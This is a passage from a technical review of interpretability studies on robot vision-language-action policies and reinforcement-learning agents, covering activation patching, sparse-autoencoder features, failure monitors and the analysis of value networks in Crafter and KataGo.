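Some of these rates depend heavily on the measure. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were near-ties, and GR00T's rate falls to 6.7% when calculated from hand velocity.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a motor program tied to absolute coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions, with activations from another run. Little computation remains after those layers, so the intervention is close to replaying that run's movements. This would send the robot to the old coordinates even if the policy had originally worked them out from the object's position.

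Their experiment on a real UR10e arm illustrates this. Copied activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random vectors of the same size did so in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs. Without the copied activations, it went to the new position, so the complete policy does use the object's current location, at least over this distance.

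A more informative test would edit only the task and let the policy calculate the position. Grant and colleagues partly separated these two steps in SmolVLA. Copying activations into its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6% and sent the arm to wrong places. Copying them into the vision-language part gave a rate of 25.6% and mostly made the arm stall. They infer that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. Repeating the vision-language edit with displaced objects could show whether the arm finds the selected object in its new position.

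### When the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues also removed the instruction. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |
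| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

All the tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy cannot infer the task from the image. In the Object suite it often can, and most of the models then succeed fairly often without an instruction. π0.5 also tends to ignore what an instruction means. When instructed not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet probes on the late layers of every model identified the type of prompt with more than 99% accuracy, so the networks retain information about the instruction, even though it often has little influence on their actions.

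Ablation reveals less about the roles of vision and language, because it measures how fragile each network is. Setting any single layer to zero reduced X-VLA's success to 0%, whereas SmolVLA still succeeded in 71.0% of Goal episodes on average when it lost one layer of its expert, compared with 74.8% normally. Copying activations from a normal run into the vision-language part of π0.5 while the instruction was empty raised success on the Goal suite from 6% to 80%. Grant and colleagues count this as evidence that vision dominates, but the normal run had the correct instruction, so the copied activations contained it.

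Li isolated the instruction better by recording only the activations at its tokens in π0 and averaging them over 20 demonstrations to get a "text latent" for each task. When Li replaced the instruction with blanks and added the text latent, the success rate rose from 16% to 82% on the Goal suite and from 28% to 94% on the Object suite. The activations at the instruction tokens are therefore enough to specify the task.

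### Which features to test, and what shape they have

Feature labels from dictionary methods are harder to check for robot policies than for board games, where a program can test them against the rules. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses the robot's movements instead. A program finds key moments in the hand's path, such as turns and stops, and groups similar moments within each task. It then ranks SAE features by whether their activity spikes or switches at those moments. The method adds a way to choose which features to test, but uses a standard SAE.

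The researchers tested features much as Lin and colleagues did in Leela, by removing or rescaling one feature's contribution and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. Keeping the uncaptured part matters because replacing OpenVLA's activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the success rate from 68% to 34.8% in the last layer and almost to zero in three earlier layers, even though the reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variance. Small errors can cause the model to select the wrong action token, and they then accumulate.

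In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the five top-ranked features lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average. Removing features chosen for high average activity lowered it by about 4 points, and removing random ones did no harm. The ranking was not informative in π0.5. Removing any single feature from its vision-language part had little effect, while removing features from its action expert caused almost complete failure under every ranking except the random one.

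Gentler edits to the expert were more revealing. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher while still succeeding in all 20 trials. A second feature, which added 6.1 centimetres in another task, came from the random sample, so movement-based ranking is not the only way to find useful features.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) changes the dictionary. An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one strength, which suits a property that is simply present to some degree. The position of a gripper varies in several dimensions, and an SAE may divide it among many features, each covering a small region. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several coordinates:

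$$\hat h = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, usually three in these experiments, and $D_g$ contains one direction for each number. The featurizer keeps only the blocks with the largest norms. The norm of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and the individual numbers indicate which version, such as a gripper that is half open on the left.

In 60 closed-loop trials, the researchers asked a policy to put one object in a basket and edited the activations at the noun to redirect it to another. The policy put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with block features and 75.0% with SAE features. The edits used an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 SAE features, but each block has three coordinates, so the block edits changed more numbers. SAE features did better when the researchers edited the image tokens, reproducing 97.3% of the effect of activation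 patching in held-out scenes, compared with 84.6% for blocks.

A block feature in π0.5 is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in a large set of demonstrations, then fine-tuned a new policy without training it on the actions in those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. To test recovery, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. The average over 15 trials rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds, compared with 4.34 seconds when they removed random data instead. (The main text gives an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds, based on five trials.) In normal trials, the new policy still completed its task every time. This is good evidence that the feature finds demonstrations that teach recovery. Testing whether π0.5 uses the feature to recover would require editing it during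 a failed grasp.

### Predicting failure from inside the policy

Two studies tested whether SAE features could predict when a robot is about to fail. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on the Long suite, where it succeeded in 51.6% of episodes, and held out 95 episodes for testing. Ahmed and colleagues tested three VLAs in simulation and π0.5 on a real arm. They kept a named feature only if, on new episodes, the named concept was true at least 90% of the time at a chosen activation level. Their monitor tracks how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off.

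Both studies report the AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Study and test | SAE features | Original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers: OpenVLA, Long suite | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Rogers: same, while recovery was still possible | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Ahmed: OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ahmed: OpenVLA, Object suite | 0.89 | 0.91 |
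| Ahmed: OpenVLA, Goal suite | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ahmed: π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Ahmed: LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Ahmed: LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ahmed: π0.5, real stove task | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Ahmed: π0.5, real cup task | 0.60 | 0.61 |

SAE features predict failure about as well as the activations they come from, so their main advantage is that people can interpret the alarm. In Ahmed and colleagues' LIBERO tests, the monitor mostly detects failures already in progress, typically 10 to 28 steps after they start. A rule that waited for an episode to run unusually long took 49 to 158 steps. The method's higher scores in these tests do not mean that it gives earlier warnings, because failed episodes continue to the time limit, and in OpenVLA about 65% of their frames come after the failure has begun.

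Rogers and colleagues tried to measure how often the monitor warned of a failure while the policy could still recover. They restored saved states of the simulator, let the policy continue four times from each, and estimated the point after which it would almost never recover. With a low alarm threshold, the monitor caught 88% of failures before this point but raised a false alarm in 64% of successful episodes. With a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

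Even the score of 0.71 may depend little on the robot's behaviour. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, and a rule that used only each task's success rate would score about 0.70 over the 500 episodes. The monitor reads image activations from the first layer, where the task should be easy to recognise. Testing it within each task would remove this advantage. The difference between 0.71 and 0.65 is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

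The features that Rogers and colleagues found seem to signal failure. Of the 30 episodes in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, but its activity typically rises and stays high while the arm hovers near an object without moving it. The researchers describe such features as markers of the outcome rather than causes.

Ahmed and colleagues have better causal evidence, though it concerns movement. In OpenVLA, they held one feature at a high value and measured how often the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while control features and random directions had almost no effect. In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Holding the feature for forward movement along one axis at a high value reduced the share of forward steps from 36% to 6%, even though the feature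 predicted that movement accurately.

Neither study used these features to prevent a failure. One could restore a state from just before failure becomes unavoidable, replace the suspect features with their values from a successful episode, and see whether the policy recovers more often. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model describe each failure from the record of named features, but it identified the correct failure type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

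### From simulation to hardware, and from task to task

The studies that used both a simulator and a robot reused their methods on the robot more than their findings. Häon and colleagues steered different models in the two settings, Grant and colleagues made new recordings on the robot arm, and both SAE studies trained new dictionaries for the arm. None of them took a feature found in simulation and tested it on a robot.

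The methods also worked less well on hardware. In the failure study, the operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed attempts showed the failure. The main monitors' confidence intervals included chance performance. A combined monitor, whose design Ahmed and colleagues had fixed in advance, did better, catching 8 of 11 failures on the stove task with one false alarm. They did not repeat the steering tests on the robot. In the event-grounded study, suppressing features kept a real arm further from the red or yellow chips it had been told to approach, but the researchers say that reliably controlling which colour it approaches remains future work.

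How well features transfer between tasks depends partly on how researchers build the dictionary. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues found in 2026 that at most a tenth of their VLA features were general, while the rest responded to particular episodes or scenes. Swann and colleagues had averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate, and many of their feature names remained accurate on a task not used to build the dictionary. But that task came from the same suite as the tasks used to build it, and each suite had its own dictionary. Names can fail even within a suite. Feature 480 marks a stalled grasp in two of Rogers and colleagues' tasks, but in a third it responds to a mug held near an open microwave.

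Li tested transfer between suites by recombining familiar tasks. A policy might have learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, and now has to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of such episodes, and none of the other VLAs exceeded 21%, although they managed about 95% on the original suites. Li then blended the text latents $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the two familiar tasks. The rule simplifies to

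$$h \leftarrow h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. The edit therefore favours the first task at the start, has no effect halfway through, and favours the second task at the end. It raised π0's success to 83%.

The network thus already had the necessary skills, but Li had to choose the two tasks and when to switch between them. π0 could also have succeeded without understanding what cream cheese is. Li found that VLAs often associate an object's name with its location in the demonstrations and reach there even when the object is elsewhere. In many of the recombined tasks, going to two of these locations in the right order would be enough. Moving the objects before blending the text latents would show how much of the 83% depends on those locations.

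## Value networks, and why agents are harder to interpret than classifiers

The failure monitors for robots predicted from a policy's activations whether an attempt would succeed. Actor-critic agents already have a network for such predictions, the critic, which is trained to predict the return. Its output is hard to interpret, even though the critic is a natural place to look for what an agent has learned about its world.

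### One number for many futures

A value is an average over everything that might follow. Suppose the value is 5 when a mouse stands at the entrance to a corridor. The corridor may hold cheese worth 10 on only half of the mouse's visits. Or the cheese may always be there, and the mouse may take a wrong turn half the time. The value is the same in both cases, but in the second it is 5 because of the mouse's own policy. Further training could teach the mouse to avoid the wrong turn, and the value would then rise to 10 although nothing in the maze had changed. By contrast, the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on what a classifier outputs.

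Differences between value predictions can mislead too. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained agents that can process a state up to eight times before acting, with a value head after each pass. In their example, acting after one pass always earns 0 and acting after two always earns 1. If the agent takes the second pass 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6. Both value heads learn from the rewards the agent received, so both predict 0.6. The difference between their predictions is zero, although the second pass raises the reward from 0 to 1.

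Salla and Stepputtis also prove that replacing the trained value heads' outputs with arbitrary numbers does not change the agent's actions, because the agent does not use those outputs to choose an action. The same is true of any plain actor-critic agent, but not of a DQN or AlphaZero, which use their value predictions to choose actions. Explaining a critic's output therefore does not by itself explain the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues attributed the value output in CoinRun to objects on the screen, but had to edit the network's weights to connect those attributions to behaviour.

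### What actors and critics encode

The CoinRun edits could affect both outputs because the actor and critic shared their layers. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared layers with separate networks on the 16 Procgen games. It measured the mutual information between the activations $Z$ that feed the output heads and four other quantities. The table shows how these measurements change when proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, uses separate networks instead of a shared one.

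| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Identifying the action between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain most of this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and accepting a defective one ends the episode. The best actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The best critic has to represent how much reward is still to come, which depends on how many parts are left. The number of parts left doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective, so an actor that had only the critic's ideal representation could do no better than reject everything.

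The number of remaining parts also differs between levels, which is why a critic tends to encode the level. For an actor this is a risk. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between the average return on the training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's activations, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. With $D$ = 10, 200 levels and $I(Z_A;L)$ = 1, the gap is at most 1. A 20% fall in the information lowers the limit to 0.89. In the experiments, separate networks did better even than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

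Information about future states in shared layers may therefore be there mainly for the critic. The mutual information estimates are imperfect, though. They sometimes implied that activations contained more information about the return than the observations they were computed from, which is impossible. Like a probe's score, mutual information also includes information that the network doesn't use.

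### Does a critic contain a world model?

To predict the return well, a critic might have to learn how the world works. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) looks for this knowledge in a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 points for each unit of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses. Naderi and colleagues changed one part of the observation at a time and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting states as an experienced player would.

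| Expected ranking | States or pairs | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe beat either alone or neither | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron ore and a stone pickaxe beat either alone or neither | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water adds most when health and stored water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| A late inventory lowers the value of both early and late states | 10,000 | 89.1% |

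A critic that ranked states at random would agree 25% of the time on the first two rows and 50% on the third. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned an implicit world model, including the rule that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

A critic could pass the diamond test without having learned that one item is useless without the other. If it added 0.2 for any diamond and 0.3 for any iron pickaxe, both together would score 0.5, more than either alone. The test would rule out such a critic if the pickaxe alone lowered the value, as a fuller inventory generally does, but the ranking doesn't establish that. A better test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. The water test makes this kind of comparison. In 98.5% of low-health states, visible water added more value when the agent's stored water was low than when it was full.

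Even a critic that combines the two correctly may not have a model of the world. All the diamond states came from one step before the agent collected its first diamond, so the critic could value them correctly using a stored rule that a diamond straight ahead plus a pickaxe is worth about 1 point, without predicting how the world changes. MuZero's value equivalence showed that a model can produce correct values while predicting the wrong next states, and a critic may produce correct values without any such model. A stronger test would use states in which the diamond is several moves away, with a clear path in one version and a wall of lava in the other.

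The inventory result is better evidence of a shortcut than of a model. The critic's estimate falls when the agent is given more tools, apparently because a full inventory usually means that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. But the swap changes only the inventory. An agent given an iron pickaxe early in the game has lost none of its unclaimed rewards and can reach the diamond sooner, so its real prospects have probably improved. Naderi and colleagues call the inventory a heuristic for progress, which fits this explanation. They judged the critic against rankings based on their knowledge of the game. A more direct check would be to run the policy in the simulator many times from each altered state and compare the average return with the critic's prediction.

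The inventory effect can also hide what the critic has learned. Stone is common and takes a wooden pickaxe to mine, but the critic usually values stone less with the pickaxe than without it. The critic may have learned that mining stone requires the pickaxe and still fail the test, because its output is a single sum of the tool's benefit and the penalty for a fuller inventory. All the results come from one training run.

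### Splitting KataGo's value among stones

One way to take a value apart is to remove pieces of the input in every combination. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did this for KataGo's estimate that White will win, expressed as log odds $v$. For a set of stones $S$, they define the interaction as

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

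where $x_T$ is the board with only the stones in $T$ left from the set under study. Suppose $v$ is 0 without two particular stones, 0.2 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 1.5 with both. Their interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1, the part of the value that appears only when both are present. Zhou and colleagues added a second type of interaction, which contributes if any stone in the set is present.

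The researchers studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the others in place. Keeping or removing each of the ten gives 1,024 boards for each position. More than 90% of the possible interactions had only small effects, but 100 to 250 usually remained for a single board. To make these easier to understand, the researchers looked for groups of stones that recur in many interactions and gave each group a share of every interaction that contains it. For example, if an interaction of four stones contributes 1.2, a group of three of those stones gets three quarters of it, or 0.9.

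Professional players helped choose 50 such groups and compared some of the results with their own judgement. In one game, adding a certain white stone to two groups lowered their contribution to White's chances, and the players agreed that the stone had little value. In another game, the players could not explain why one group of three stones contributed 1.00 in White's favour while a group that shared two of those stones contributed 1.15 in Black's.

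These puzzling cases may reflect knowledge that people lack, which Zhou and colleagues hoped to find, or they may be artifacts of the method. Removing five white stones and no black ones leaves a board that hardly ever occurs in a real game. KataGo's estimates levelled off on such lopsided boards, and the researchers had to correct for this. Removing a stone also changes the liberties of its neighbours, so an effect that seems due to shape may come from a threat to capture.

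The small number of strong interactions is also partly a result of the fitting. The method searches for the sparsest explanation and can adjust each output by up to 0.38, enough to turn a 50% chance of winning into 59%. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, it would give the same answer for two networks that compute the same values in different ways. To connect an interaction with a mechanism, researchers would have to find a channel whose removal eliminates that interaction and leaves the others unchanged.

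### Reading value from a policy

A policy may also encode value without a value head. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) studied language models that earn 1 point for each answer a program marks as correct. The value of a problem is then the probability that the model will solve it. They trained a linear probe on activations from the end of the problem and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.834 with the share of eight answers that were correct.

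They also compared the probe with separate critics, most of them fully trained networks as large as the policy. The probe had the smaller average error in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the higher correlation in 18. The comparison favours the probe, because the critic received only the problem, while the probe also received an attempt at solving it. With activations from the problem alone, the probe's correlation fell to 0.569, compared with 0.676 for the critic in a similar test on mathematics. Most of the information about value therefore seems to appear while the model is working on the answer.

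Choi and colleagues used the probe in place of a critic during training and got slightly better results than with a full-sized critic. They did not test whether the model itself uses the information the probe reads, for example to decide when to check its work. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction to lower the predicted value would show whether the model then checks its work more often.

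### Reasons why agents may be harder

A classifier usually learns from a fixed collection of examples, whereas an agent's policy determines which states it learns from, which complicates comparisons between agents. Garcin and colleagues found that an actor with its own network had 37% more information about the return than a network shared with the critic, although nothing trained the separate actor to predict the return. The critic influenced it only through the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. The actor had more information because the agent was visiting states whose observations contained more information about the return. The share of that information that the actor extracted had not changed significantly. A researcher who compared the two agents on their own episodes could easily have attributed this difference in the data to the network.

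Testing both networks on the same states avoids that mistake, as when McGrath and colleagues ran every version of AlphaZero on one set of human games. It does not remove the effect of the training data on what each network learned. Salla and Stepputtis tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the network by swapping data between a one-pass policy and their adaptive one. In a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, the one-pass policy scored 0.320 when trained on data from its own kind and 0.352 when trained on data from the adaptive kind. The adaptive policy scored 0.357 on the one-pass data and 0.487 on data from its own kind. Most of the gain from 0.320 to 0.487 required changing both the data and the policy, so it can't be divided neatly into a part due to each.

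Labels can also depend on the agent's behaviour, like the push directions that Bush and colleagues probed for in Sokoban. Whether the agent will push a box to the right depends on its policy, so retraining the agent may change the labels. Relabelling is mostly an inconvenience in Sokoban, because a program can finish the episode quickly. It was more of a burden for Choi and colleagues, whose labels were success rates of a model that was still learning. They updated the probe at every training step, and its accuracy then stayed stable.

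The robot experiments ran into a further problem: an edited agent soon reaches states that the original would not have visited. Salla and Stepputtis give a formula that makes the consequence precise. If $\ell(s)$ is the return an agent loses by making one decision in state $s$ by its own policy $\pi$ instead of the optimal one $\pi^*$, then its total loss is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

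Here $J$ is the expected return from the start, and $d_\pi$ is the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, an average loss of 0.01 per decision lowers the expected return by 1. But the average is over the states the edited agent visits, so measuring an edit's effect in the states the original agent visits can give the wrong total.

Researchers can keep the states fixed by measuring single decisions, as in the chess experiments and Häon and colleagues' speed test, but then they don't learn how the effects accumulate. Language models also have this problem, since a model's edited output becomes part of its later input, but a classifier that labels one image at a time doesn't.

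Some also say that the reward does not identify a single goal. In Crafter, 69% of the test episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. The reward may explain why. The agent loses points when it loses health but not when it dies in lava, so if it has few rewards left to collect, it can do better by ending the episode before it starves. An observer might instead think that it had never learned to avoid lava. Just before entering the lava, the agent was low on food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, yet it had full health in 57.2%. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped.

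The penalty would also have taught a careless agent to avoid lava, so the agent's condition before the penalty is better evidence. The critic predicted a negative return in 71.8% of these states, yet the agent still entered the lava, which can happen when the critic has no part in choosing actions. Classifiers can involve the same kind of uncertainty. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, the labels don't determine whether a classifier should respond to cows or to grass. Agents differ mainly in that a wrong guess about the goal can affect a whole course of action.

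Finally, some of an agent's skill may lie in a search outside the network. The interactions that Zhou and colleagues extracted explain KataGo's value estimate for one position, but not the move the full program would play after examining thousands of others. The outputs of a single network can also disagree. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the value head usually rates the winning move above the one favored by the policy head, and a search can use that rating. This difficulty is comparatively easy to manage because researchers can switch the search off, but KataGo's losses to cyclic attacks show that the network's errors can still matter with the search on.

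### Where agents are easier

Games also give researchers advantages over photographs and text. Naderi and colleagues could swap the inventories of 10,000 pairs of game states and leave the rest of each observation unchanged. Removing an object from a photograph, by contrast, means inventing whatever was behind it, and changing one fact in a paragraph often changes its wording and length too. A game's rules also supply labels, as they did for the sparse features in Leela.

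With an exact simulator, researchers can measure what a critic is supposed to predict by restoring a state, running the same policy from it a thousand times and averaging the returns. There is no equivalent for an image classifier given a new photograph, because a person has to decide what the photograph shows. Choi and colleagues could estimate the value of a problem by sampling answers only because a program could mark them.

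Researchers can generate a practically unlimited number of test positions, but not all of them are useful. An altered position can easily be unlike anything the network was trained on, as Zhou and colleagues' lopsided Go boards show. In chess, changing one concept usually changes others as well, which is one reason Jenner and colleagues had to filter their altered puzzles carefully.

These advantages come from the environment rather than from the agent. A small network that plays CoinRun may be easier to study than an image classifier of the same size, because researchers can generate levels and count how often each hazard kills the player. A policy for a physical robot is harder to study than either, because nobody can restore a real kitchen to exactly the same state and someone has to move objects by hand to test each counterfactual.
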